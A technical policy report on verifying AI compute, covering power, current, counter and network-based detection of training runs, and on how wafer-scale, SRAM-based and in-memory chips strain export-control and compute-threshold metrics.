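In a large training run, every chip works through its own examples, and then all the chips stop to combine their corrections to the model. No chip can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so power is high while the chips compute and drops while they communicate. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for server racks, gives the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating. Computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025). Power also drops when a run saves a checkpoint, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025). Inference has no shared cycle like this, because requests arrive at different times and the servers keep adding new ones to the batch.

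Swings this large show up on the grid. In a year of measurements by Dominion, a Virginia utility, the load rose and fell about 0.4 times a second. Engineers first took this for a stability problem, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*

Google has seen the same pattern on its TPU clusters. In *Balance of power*, Gan and Ranganathan (2025) report power swings of tens of megawatts that can repeat every few seconds for weeks or months. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from the training method rather than Nvidia's hardware. It should appear on any chips that pause at every training step to combine results, but this is still an inference for chips other than GPUs and TPUs.

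### One meter for a whole data centre

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the power of an entire facility. They had no recordings from a real one, so they simulated training with Ko and Zhu's model and wrote their own model of inference. Their detector works like this:

1. The verifier records five minutes of power and cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second frames.
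2. A program measures how strongly the power swings in each frame at frequencies from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It looks for a strong frequency that persists from frame to frame. The frequency may drift, but every jump lowers the score.
4. If the score passes a threshold that only 1 percent of the simulated inference recordings pass, the verifier counts the recording as training.

Step 3 allows for drift because one overheating GPU or congested link slows the whole run and makes its rhythm wander. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98 percent of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23 percent of runs whose rhythm typically wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. The new detector found all of the runs with that much drift, and 96 percent of those with the largest drift in the experiment.

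A modest meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 percent, because each average covers about one full cycle and the swing cancels out.

At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 windows. The team therefore also combined the evidence over a whole day and held false alarms to 0.1 percent per day-long run. When they simulated operators who disguised their training, they detected the hardest case in 27 percent of five-minute windows and 87 percent of day-long runs.

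These numbers are only as reliable as the simulation behind them. Its assumptions about training are probably conservative, since it uses power dips of about 30 percent between steps and the *EasyRider* example has a dip of 80 percent. The inference model is weaker because nobody has checked it against measurements, and the threshold depends on it. Some genuine inference may also be rhythmic, such as when many servers process large batches of prompts together. The detector only identifies a regular schedule, which doesn't establish that the work is training.

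It also searches a fixed range of frequencies. If the swings on a TPU cluster repeat every four seconds (0.25 cycles per second), they fall just below that range. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but would have to know to do so.

Facility-scale detection also depends on large training runs needing a lot of power. In the *EasyRider* example each GPU accounts for 700 watts, so the 10,000 H100s that reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days would draw about 7 megawatts while computing. Chips that did the same arithmetic with a tenth of the energy would draw 0.7 megawatts, which is 7 percent of the load in a data centre with an AI load of 10 megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues gave the training run 90 percent of the AI load in their main tests and never less than 20 percent.

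For a run spread over several sites, the grid operator may have the better view. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, use the power readings that substations already send about once a second. They calculate how much of the variation at all the sites follows a single shared pattern. In the simplest case, where every pair of sites has the same correlation:

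shared fraction = (1 + (number of sites − 1) × correlation) ÷ number of sites

The fraction is 0.33 for three unrelated sites and 0.8 for three sites with a correlation of 0.7. The method worked well on a simulated grid with three AI data centres. The team assumes that power spikes during communication, whereas the other sources report a drop, but the fraction would rise either way. A high fraction shows that the sites are moving together, which is useful for planning reserve power but only suggests training.

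### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Utilities want to reduce these power swings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a US utility, limits a facility's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. The facility detector uses only frequencies within that range.

The industry already has several ways to reduce these power swings. Google changed its TPU compiler to balance the chips' activity, which cut the swings by nearly half in a test and reduced performance by less than 1 percent. Nvidia builds energy storage into the power supplies of its GB300 systems and says this can reduce peak demand on the grid by up to 30 percent. Microsoft reports that smoothing on the GPU combined with energy storage gives the utility a "clean load". With *EasyRider*, the load on the grid would change only gradually, over tens of seconds.

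So the signal that depends least on the type of chip could disappear from the utility's side of the meter even if nobody is hiding anything. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the energy storage and the chips. If the storage is inside the racks, as in Nvidia's design, the verifier needs meters there too, which is a much larger installation than a cheap check at the site entrance.

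### Current and counters at a single chip

Measurements taken closer to the chip contain much more information. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at ten million samples per second. The recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads.

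Their classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and then whether that work is training. It was right 97 percent of the time on models left out of its training data, while always guessing "training" would have scored 55 percent. The main sign of training is the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters at the end of a training step. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the arithmetic units do less work and the current drops briefly. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still 95 percent with about 38,000 samples per second, so a verifier could use a slower instrument.

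The pair also made 680 recordings of training disguised with four strategies. They tested a classifier on each strategy, giving it examples of the other three but none of the one being tested. It detected at least 99 percent of the training for three strategies and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the optimizer update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) identifies training without a probe, using once-a-second readings from nine counters that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 43 to 87 percent against the hardest disguises, when the classifier had no examples of them. These figures hold only if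 nobody has tampered with the counters.

About 3 percent of the half-minute windows without training set off a false alarm. At that rate, a single chip that did no training would produce about 88 false alarms a day, so here too a verifier would have to combine evidence over time.

Recognising training is also easier than measuring how much of it took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured how the energy per operation on Nvidia A100s varies with the number format and the values being processed. It varies so much that a verifier with only a power recording can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the machine could do in the declared format over the whole period. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure falls to 0.059.

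### Comparing a chip with its own record

A verifier can also check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared, without knowing what training looks like in general. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of supply current from one H200. A program learned the current patterns of the permitted work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle) and flagged anything else.

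The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous day-long run, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy server is quite uncertain. The language model also had only 168 million parameters.

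An alarm means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, which was correct because those programs were undeclared.

The monitor's weak point is its reference recording. In one test, the reference lacked idle time, and the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle period. An inspector would notice that, but a reference that includes prohibited work is more dangerous because the monitor can then miss training. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and later run some known training to check that the monitor detects it. They would also need to record on several days, because a monitor using a reference from a few minutes of one day flagged 29 percent of legitimate text generation on other days.

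### What would carry over to another chip

| Signal | What it rests on | Evidence outside Nvidia hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rhythm of training steps | Training that stops at every step to combine results | Google saw it on TPUs, but none of these studies tried a detector there |
| Fine pattern of the current | The chip, its power supply and its software | None in these studies |
| On-chip counters | Counters that the maker chose to include | None in these studies |
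| Match with declared work | A recording from the chip under inspection | None in these studies |

The fine pattern in current draw is the least likely to carry over to other chip designs. On an H200, the optimizer update shows up as a dip because the chip has to move all the parameters between its memory and its processor while doing little arithmetic. A chip with much faster memory, or one that updates parameters where they are stored, might have a shorter dip or none. If this inference from the mechanism is right, even the feature with the clearest physical explanation depends on the GPU's memory being separate from its processor.

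When Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight of their nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99.4 percent accurate. When they trained it on a single consumer GPU, accuracy on data-centre GPUs often fell below 50 percent. A classifier can apparently handle a new chip if it has been trained on enough similar ones. But all nine GPUs came from Nvidia, and for a first analog or neuromorphic chip there would be no similar chips to train on.

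A change of workload can break a classifier even on the same chip. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published, again on an H200. One labelled every window of genuine prompt reading as training. The other labelled nearly all of those windows correctly but completely missed one disguised run. Developers should therefore expect to retrain such classifiers for every chip design at least, and probably for new kinds of work too.

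Comparing a chip with its own record looks like the best of the chip-level methods for unfamiliar hardware, because the verifier needs no training examples from similar chips. But someone has to check that declared workloads produce stable patterns on the new chip, and that training produces different ones. Noise or spikes that vary with the data could make this harder.

### Network traffic

Network monitoring usually assumes that training needs far more traffic between chips than inference does. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sensibly limits this assumption to "the algorithms of 2025". If the assumption holds, inspectors could restrict chips to inference by connecting them with slow cables.

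Network traffic during training depends heavily on the algorithm. The corrections for a model with 10 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Each copy of the model sends 20 gigabytes per second if it shares its corrections every second, but averages under 9 megabytes per second if it shares them every 38 minutes, the interval INTELLECT-1 used. A change in training method can therefore remove most of this signal without a change of chip. Kimpson and colleagues likewise limit their power detector to training that synchronises at every step.

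Traffic inside a server is even less informative. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that training and inference both benefit from splitting work among a server's chips, so heavy traffic there may not distinguish them. They also consider the number of chips in a job a poor guide under a treaty, where one customer effectively controls all the work.

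None of these proposals has a measured detection rate. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem whether a verifier could use tapped data, covering everything the chips sent one another, to show that they ran only the declared job. The tap would also miss work that stays inside one large chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the tap on the data centre's links to the outside world instead. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor can later pick a hash and require the operator to send the data behind it to a secure facility for checking. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of every hash that goes to the auditor, so neither side has to trust the other's processor. The team has published a design and expects that a few engineers could build a demonstration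 device in a few months.

This tap is meant to stop the results of a secret job from leaving unnoticed, but it can't reveal the job while it runs. The outside cables carry the same kinds of traffic whatever chips are in the building, so the tap should work unchanged with a new design. However, checking the data it captures still means rerunning the job, which does depend on the chip.

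## Wafer-scale and on-chip-memory processors

Network monitors depend on traffic between chips, and some processors produce much less of it. The American company Cerebras builds a processor that does the arithmetic of about 16 Nvidia H100s on one piece of silicon, so most of the traffic that would cross the network in a GPU cluster stays inside the chip. Groq, also American, designed a chip of ordinary size, with software that plans its every step in advance. Both chips lack HBM and keep a trained model's parameters in on-chip SRAM, which makes them very fast at generating text for a single user.

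### Cerebras's wafer-scale engine

A factory normally prints many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer and cuts them apart, but Cerebras leaves them joined. Its third-generation chip, the WSE-3, has 84 identical blocks, with wires running across the strips where a saw would usually cut. It measures 46,225 square millimetres, about 57 times the area of an H200's processor.

The chip has 900,000 small cores. According to *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026), each core has an arithmetic unit, 48 kilobytes of SRAM and a router that passes 32-bit messages to the four neighbouring cores. The SRAM totals 44 gigabytes, and the cores together can read it at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) per second.

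Every wafer has flaws, and a chip this large would never work if it needed all of its cores. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) reports that each wafer has 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. For each batch of wafers, Cerebras orders a custom pattern for the upper wiring layers to route signals around the dead cores. As a result, nearly every wafer is usable.

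A large model doesn't fit in 44 gigabytes, especially during training. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Cerebras streams the parameters instead:

1. An external store called MemoryX holds all the parameters and sends them to the wafer one layer at a time.
2. The wafer applies each layer to the training examples, whose intermediate results stay in its SRAM.
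3. In the backward pass, the wafer works out the corrections for each layer and sends them back.
4. MemoryX updates the parameters.

During inference, the parameters instead stay on the wafer, because its external links carry only 150 gigabytes per second in total, which is far too slow to stream them for every token. Cerebras splits models too large for one wafer by layer across several, using four for Llama 3 70B, and only the activations pass between wafers.

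In August 2026 Cerebras announced the WSE-3 Turbo, which uses the same silicon as the WSE-3 but runs at about twice the clock speed. The company's new CS-4 system puts three of these chips in a rack.

### Groq's processor

A GPU determines many details of execution as it runs, such as which data to keep in a cache and which group of threads to run next. For Groq's language processing unit (LPU), the compiler, which is the software that translates a program for the chip, sets these details in advance. It specifies what each unit does on each clock cycle and when each number moves, including between chips. The running time is therefore known before the program starts.

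The latest LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it can read at about 150 terabytes per second. A model with 70 gigabytes of parameters needs at least 140 of these chips. Groq's design therefore spreads a model over many small processors, while Cerebras uses a few huge ones. In December 2025 Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license Groq's technology, and it now plans to pair LPUs with its GPUs for inference.

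### Inference now, and a little training

OpenAI is Cerebras's most important customer. In its share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) values their deal at more than $20 billion and says OpenAI will deploy 750 megawatts of its hardware. A WSE-3 draws about 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 of them, which together would match the arithmetic speed of about 470,000 H100s. That is roughly a tenth of what the five largest chip designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025 alone. But the wafers already serve frontier models. The "Ultrafast" mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs on them, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

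Public evidence of large-scale training is limited. Cerebras has trained its own family of language models, and the Emirati company G42 runs a network of Cerebras supercomputers called Condor Galaxy. In a 2024 press release reposted by TechPowerUp, a G42 executive said the network had trained "some of the leading open-source models", but cited their downloads rather than their size.

The third Condor Galaxy machine has 64 wafers. At 40 percent utilisation, they would take 36 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations at their advertised speed, or 289 days at the best estimate of their dense speed.

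### An advertised speed that counts zeros

Cerebras advertises 125 petaFLOP/s for the WSE-3 with 16-bit numbers, or 125,000 trillion operations per second. Multiplying that by 16 bits gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,000,000. Dividing the TPP by the chip's area gives a performance density of 43.

According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the WSE-3's 125 petaFLOP/s is a sparse peak, and Cerebras has disclosed no dense equivalent. Export officials count only the dense speed. Nvidia's sparse speeds are twice its dense speeds, but the ratio for Cerebras's chips is much larger. The earlier WSE-2 was advertised at 75 petaFLOP/s, while Gwennap's *Cerebras Dives Into WSE Architecture* gives 7.5. For the WSE-3, Xie and colleagues say Cerebras assumed a sparse speed eight times the dense speed, so the dense speed would be 15.6 petaFLOP/s. It would be 12.5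 with the factor of ten used in xpu.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2’s FP16 Performance* (2024).

The sparse figure reflects a real hardware capability. Each core computes only when data arrives, so the system can skip zeros. If seven of every eight parameters are zero, the wafer still does 15.6 petaFLOP/s of arithmetic but finishes the layer in an eighth of the time a dense layer would take. A chip that multiplied all the zeros would need 125 petaFLOP/s to match that speed. Few developers train models with that many zeros, and Xie and colleagues call the dense speed the one that developers actually use.

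Counting arithmetic units works well for checking the WSE-2's dense speed but leaves the WSE-3's uncertain by a factor of about 1.3. The WSE-2 has 850,000 cores and a 1.1 GHz clock, so 7.5 petaFLOP/s corresponds to eight operations per core per clock cycle, or four multiply-accumulates. According to xpu.pub, the WSE-3 has twice the 16-bit hardware. If that means 16 operations per core per cycle and the clock is unchanged, its 900,000 cores do 15.8 petaFLOP/s, which supports the estimate by Xie and colleagues. But the clock speed is an assumption, so this doesn't rule out the lower figure of 12.5 petaFLOP/s.

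The table shows how the choice affects the US limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, which is 12,000,000 TPP per data centre.

| Chip and speed used | PetaFLOP/s, 16-bit | TPP | Density | Wafers that reach 12,000,000 TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WSE-3, advertised | 125 | 2,000,000 | 43.3 | 6 |
| WSE-3, dense (one eighth) | 15.6 | 250,000 | 5.4 | 48 |
| WSE-3, dense (one tenth) | 12.5 | 200,000 | 4.3 | 60 |
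| WSE-3 Turbo, advertised | 250 | 4,000,000 | 86.5 | 3 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, dense (one eighth) | 31.3 | 500,000 | 10.8 | 24 |
| WSE-3 Turbo, dense (one tenth) | 25 | 400,000 | 8.7 | 30 |

Every rating puts a single wafer under the strictest chip controls, since even the lowest is more than 40 times the 4,800 TPP threshold. But the choice of rating greatly changes how many racks an operator can have within the limit. One CS-4 rack comes to exactly 12,000,000 TPP at the advertised speed, so a second would exceed the limit. At the dense speed, eight to ten racks fit.

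The export rule is clearly meant to use the dense figure. But it also presumes that a chip's maximum speed is the highest one its maker claims, and Cerebras claims only the sparse one. The specifications that StorageReview reproduces include a footnote identifying the figure as sparse, but the company's product page, *The Future of AI is Wafer Scale*, gives 250 petaflops without mentioning sparsity. An official can ask Cerebras for the dense figure, but that doesn't help a researcher who estimates the world's computing capacity from published figures.

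The error carries over to comparisons with GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras launches 900,000-core 125 PetaFLOPS wafer-scale processor for AI* equates one WSE-3 with about 62 H100s, which follows from dividing one chip's sparse peak by the other's. Because Cerebras assumes far more zeros than Nvidia, that figure is about four times too high, and dividing the dense peaks gives about 16.

The WSE-3's performance density, calculated from dense throughput, is 5.4, well below the H200's 19, because SRAM takes up half of the wafer and counts towards its area. If Cerebras cut the wafer into its 84 blocks, each would have a TPP of about 3,000 and would fall under the more lenient part of the export entry. Performance density therefore favours any design that uses much of its silicon for memory, even though that memory makes these chips good at inference.

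### Rules that count chips or links

A cap of 1,000 linked chips would allow the equivalent of 16,000 H100s if each chip were a wafer. Any rule based on the number of units, such as a requirement to report large shipments, has the same problem.

Rules based on the bandwidth of a chip's external links work less well. The WSE-3's links carry 150 gigabytes per second each way, or 300 counting both directions. On a plain reading, the original US controls of October 2022 would have missed this chip, the largest ever made, because their threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Its cores exchange data at 26.8 petabytes per second, but that traffic stays on the wafer.

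Link speed and sparsity can both make compute thresholds ambiguous, as the revoked Executive Order 14110 shows. Its thresholds were 10²⁰ operations per second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Cerebras (2024) advertised clusters of up to 2,048 WSE-3 systems with a total speed of 2.56 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is above the first threshold. Their dense speed, which excludes gains from sparsity, is about 3.2 × 10¹⁹, which is below it. Each network link ran at exactly 100 gigabits per second, so whether the clusters met the network threshold was also open to dispute.

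### Memory bandwidth that isn't DRAM

To qualify for the easier US licence policy on China, a chip needs a DRAM bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second as well as a TPP under 21,000. The bandwidth limit is meant to catch chips that are good at inference. These are the figures for an H200 and the two SRAM designs:

| Chip | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Bandwidth of the memory that holds the parameters in inference (GB/s) |
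| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Groq LPU | 0 | about 150,000 |
| WSE-3 | 0 | 21,000,000 |

A wafer can reach the DRAM in MemoryX only through its network links. The rule counts that traffic as interconnect bandwidth, and even if officials counted it as memory bandwidth instead, it would add only 150 gigabytes per second.

The TPP limit excludes the WSE-3 from the easier treatment, but it probably does not exclude Groq's LPU. An LPU stays under 21,000 TPP unless it does more than 2,625 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second. The H200 does 1,979 trillion with a processor near the maximum printable size, and an LPU gives up much of its area to SRAM. That leaves only the DRAM limit to exclude the LPU, which would pass it because it uses no DRAM. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule restricts the policy to chips already on sale in the United States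 in January 2026, and Nvidia had not yet produced the latest LPU.

Future products make the definition look even stranger. Nvidia's planned LP40 will have extra SRAM stacked on the processor, and the rule would leave traffic between the two out of both bandwidth figures. Cerebras has shown a concept for bonding a whole wafer of DRAM to its processor, which would take the processor's DRAM bandwidth from zero to a very high figure.

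If regulators included SRAM in the bandwidth limit, they would need to specify the memory that holds the parameters, because GPUs also have SRAM, in caches much faster than their HBM. The resulting figure would also overstate the gain in speed. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, note that Cerebras markets the Turbo as having 2,000 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin GPU but claims at most a 30-fold gain in speed for each user. Once memory is that fast, other delays limit speed. Memory capacity is also a constraint. Xie, Shan and Chu estimate that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and a long context needs at least 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once.

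TPP also misses the difference between these chips and GPUs, because it doesn't measure memory bandwidth. With 8-bit parameters and one user, a chip does two operations for each byte it reads. An H200 can read 4.8 trillion bytes per second, so it does at most 9.6 trillion operations per second, about half a percent of its 8-bit peak. Sixteen H200s do at most 154 trillion. One WSE-3 has about the same TPP as those 16 GPUs, but its memory is fast enough to use all its arithmetic units, so in theory it does 15,600 trillion operations per second, about 100 times as many. In practice, Xie and colleagues expect 2,000 tokens per second for each user from a WSE-3 and 100 to 200 from Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. TPP compares the chips much more fairly for training and for serving many users at once.

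The count of operations is still well defined on these chips, but the rating is a weaker guide to what an owner can do with them. A verifier who assumes GPU-like utilisation could also be badly wrong. Independent measurements would help, but the benchmarking study *DABench-LLM* (2026) had to use the older WSE-2 system because chip-level data for the newer one weren't public.

### Fewer things to watch

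Cerebras's wafers are easy to count. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC makes all of them, according to Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*. Since nearly every wafer is usable, the number Cerebras orders is close to the number of processors it can sell. For GPUs, an outsider would have to guess how many chips on each wafer work.

There are also few buyers. Two organisations in the United Arab Emirates accounted for 86 percent of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, according to the *Risk Factors* section of its stock-market filing. That concentration won't last if the OpenAI deal goes ahead. Cerebras also rents out its chips through a cloud service, which brings back the problem of remote customers.

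Wafers are also hard to hide. They need custom cooling, and the WSE-3 draws about 1.6 watts for every trillion dense operations per second, compared with 0.7 for an H100. A large training run on wafers would therefore show up on a site's power meter at least as clearly as one on GPUs. The pattern of power use over time may differ, however. In Cerebras's streaming mode, MemoryX updates the parameters rather than the wafer, so the processor's current might not show the usual dip that a classifier trained on GPUs relies on.

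Because Groq's chip follows a fixed schedule, an auditor with the compiled program can work out how many operations each run takes, as with Graphcore's processor, and then needs only the number of runs. The schedule also fixes the order of additions, which removes the main reason that honest reruns give different results. An operator could still run a second, undeclared program while the chip was supposed to be idle, so the auditor would need attestation of everything the chip loaded. Groq's chip would be a good test case for metering inference, but it would reveal little about metering training, since Groq built it for inference.

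### A meter at the edge of the wafer

Petrie and Aarne's proposed interlock would inspect everything that enters or leaves a chip. On a GPU, this means watching memory, fast links to other GPUs and the network. A wafer in the WSE-3 system has far fewer such connections. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* explains that the host computer handles all data streaming and starts every program over Ethernet. The data pass through twelve reprogrammable chips that act as network cards. A regulator might be able to add a meter there without changing the wafer, though nobody seems to have tried.

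In streaming mode, such a meter could do more than detect activity. Each training step sends one set of corrections back to MemoryX. For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 200 gigabytes, so 200 terabytes of corrections would mean 1,000 steps. The training tokens enter by the same route. If there were 4 million per step, the model method gives:

6 × 100 × 10⁹ parameters × 4 × 10⁶ tokens × 1,000 steps = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

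No chip rating is involved, so the confusion over sparsity drops out.

Inference split across several wafers would also produce measurable traffic between them. For each token, Llama 3 70B sends 8,192 numbers from one wafer to the next, or about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. If 16 gigabytes passed from one wafer to the next, that would correspond to about a million tokens, which take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations.

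MemoryX could also help inspectors fingerprint a model. Shavit's scheme fingerprints the parameters on a random sample of chips, because a large model is spread over many GPUs. With streaming, the whole model sits in MemoryX, where an inspector could fingerprint all of it at once.

A developer could make the meter's byte count too low by compressing the corrections or leaving out zeros. Reprogrammable network cards make a meter easy to install but also easy to tamper with. The CS-4 adds direct links between wafers, so an inspector would have to cover those too. A developer could also train a small enough model entirely on the wafer, without streaming, and the meter would record little more than the training data going in. Common training methods keep about 16 bytes per parameter, so the wafer's 44 gigabytes could hold a model of up to roughly 2.7 billion parameters, or fewer once intermediate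 results take up space.

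## Processing in and near memory

Cerebras and Groq put memory close to the arithmetic units, but each parameter still has to move from a memory cell to a separate multiplier. Other designs shorten that distance further or eliminate the move. These chips are mostly digital and clocked, so their operations should be easy to count. But rules that treat memory and processors as different products complicate the accounting, as does one design in which a single multiplication takes dozens of steps.

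### From DRAM banks to a fixed model

A DRAM chip consists of many banks that can all deliver data at once, but its external connections are too narrow to carry it all. Samsung's HBM-PIM, presented in 2021, has small arithmetic units beside the banks of an HBM stack, where they can use the data before it reaches those connections. SK hynix's AiM does the same in GDDR6, the memory that graphics cards use. UPMEM, a French company, puts small programmable cores into ordinary server memory, and a fully equipped server has about 2,500 of them.

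Arithmetic can also be done inside SRAM. The American company d-Matrix builds digital multipliers into SRAM arrays, and its Corsair card has 2 gigabytes of SRAM across two packages. GSI Technology, another American company, makes the Gemini-II, which has about a million tiny processors that each handle one bit at a time. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds a finished model into the wiring of the chip instead of storing the model's parameters.

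| Chip | Top speed | Can it train models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung HBM-PIM, per stack | 1.2 trillion 16-bit operations per second | Only as memory for a processor that does |
| SK hynix AiM, per chip | About 1 trillion 16-bit operations per second | Not designed for it |
| UPMEM | Depends heavily on the program | Small ones, such as decision trees |
| d-Matrix Corsair, per card | 2,400 trillion 8-bit or 9,600 trillion 4-bit operations per second | Not designed for it |
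| GSI Gemini-II | 57 trillion operations per second, multiplying 8-bit by 4-bit numbers | Perhaps small ones; sold for inference and search |
| Taalas HC1 | 17,000 tokens per second for one user | No |

None of these chips is a plausible way to train a frontier model. In training, a processor reads a parameter once and uses it on thousands of tokens, so shortening the distance between memory and processor helps much less than it does when a chip generates text for one user. Replacing the six memory stacks of an H200 with HBM-PIM would add 7.2 trillion operations per second to the chip's 989.5 trillion, an increase of less than 1 percent.

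### What Gemini-II counts as an operation

GSI Technology's *Matrix Multiplication and Efficiency of Multimodal LLM with Gemini-II* (2026) sets out the chip's arithmetic in full, which is unusual for a maker. Each of its 1,048,576 bit processors can add two single bits, plus a carry, once per clock tick. It multiplies the way people do on paper, one digit at a time. An n-bit number times an m-bit number takes n × m of these small additions, and adding the product to a running total of k bits takes k more:

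steps per multiply-accumulate = n × m + k

For an 8-bit and a 4-bit number, the product can be 12 bits long, so k is 12 and the total is 8 × 4 + 12 = 44 steps. At 1.2 billion ticks per second, the chip's speed is:

2 × 1,048,576 × 1.2 × 10⁹ ÷ 44 = 57 × 10¹² operations per second

The first and last rows below follow from the same formula, and the other three are GSI's own figures. The last column is the export rating, which is the speed multiplied by the length of the longer input.

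| Inputs (bits) | Steps | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × 8 | 80 | 31.5 | 252 |
| 8 × 4 | 44 | 57 | 456 |
| 8 × 2 | 26 | 97 | 776 |
| 4 × 2 | 14 | 180 | 720 |
| 8 × 1 | 17 | 148 | 1,184 |

Someone could also count the one-bit additions. There are about 1,260 trillion per second regardless of number format, 22 times the figure for 8-by-4-bit arithmetic, though both figures are correct. A GPU's multiplier also consists of one-bit adders, but they all finish within one or a few clock cycles, so nobody thinks of counting them.

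A count of operations is well defined only if "operation" is defined, and California's law, which sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, doesn't define it. A job with 10²⁵ operations' worth of 8-by-4-bit multiply-accumulates needs 2.2 × 10²⁶ one-bit additions, so it is below the threshold if we count the multiply-accumulates and above it if we count the additions. The sensible unit is the multiply-accumulate specified in the program, because it stays the same when the job moves to another chip. I expect a court would agree, but the law would be better if it defined the unit explicitly.

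The export rating does fix the operation, but it still needs a bit length. Under the rule, the format with the highest TPP counts, and Gemini-II's programmers can choose almost any format. GSI mentions a customer in medical research who used 2,048-bit numbers. If one input has a single bit and the other has n, the formula becomes:

TPP = 2 × 1,258 × n ÷ (2n + 1)

As n grows, the chip's TPP approaches 1,258, which is below 1,600, the lowest TPP at which the controls apply. But a chip with twice as many bit processors would have a TPP of 504 with 8-by-8-bit arithmetic and a ceiling of about 2,500, so whether the controls apply to it could depend on a number format that hardly anyone uses.

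d-Matrix's Corsair has a milder version of this problem. Halving both inputs cuts n × m to a quarter, and d-Matrix duly advertises four times the speed at 4 bits. Each of the card's two packages therefore has a TPP of 9,600 at 8 bits and 19,200 at 4. Even the higher figure is under the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review of exports to China. The card's DRAM is also far slower than the rule's limit, although each package can read its SRAM at about 75,000 gigabytes per second, over 15 times the H200's memory speed.

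Gemini-II's peak speed is also optimistic for real work. Matrix multiplication needs long runs of multiply-accumulates, so the running total has to be wider, and the chip has to send each new input to all its processors. According to GSI's figures, each 8-by-4-bit multiply-accumulate takes 63 steps instead of 44 in runs of 64, which lowers the speed to 40 trillion operations per second.

A maker's headline figure may not even refer to multiplication. GSI rates its previous chip at 25 trillion operations per second, but these are 8-bit additions, according to *Characterizing and Optimizing Realistic Workloads on a Commercial Compute-in-SRAM Device* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The team used the chip to search large document collections for passages that a language model could use. It matched the speed of an Nvidia A6000 GPU while using 1/118 to 1/54 of the energy. The team simulated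 the connection to fast external memory and measured the rest. A verifier who estimated work from electricity use, using a conversion factor for GPUs, would miss nearly all of this job.

### Memory or processor?

Export entry 3A090 has separate parts for processors and for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security added the memory part in December 2024 because Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. That part covers DRAM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack, a limit every HBM stack then in production exceeded.

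The memory part of the export controls excludes packages that combine HBM with logic if their "dominant function" is processing. BIS says officials should judge those packages by TPP and performance density instead. HBM attached to a logic chip that only controls it still counts as memory.

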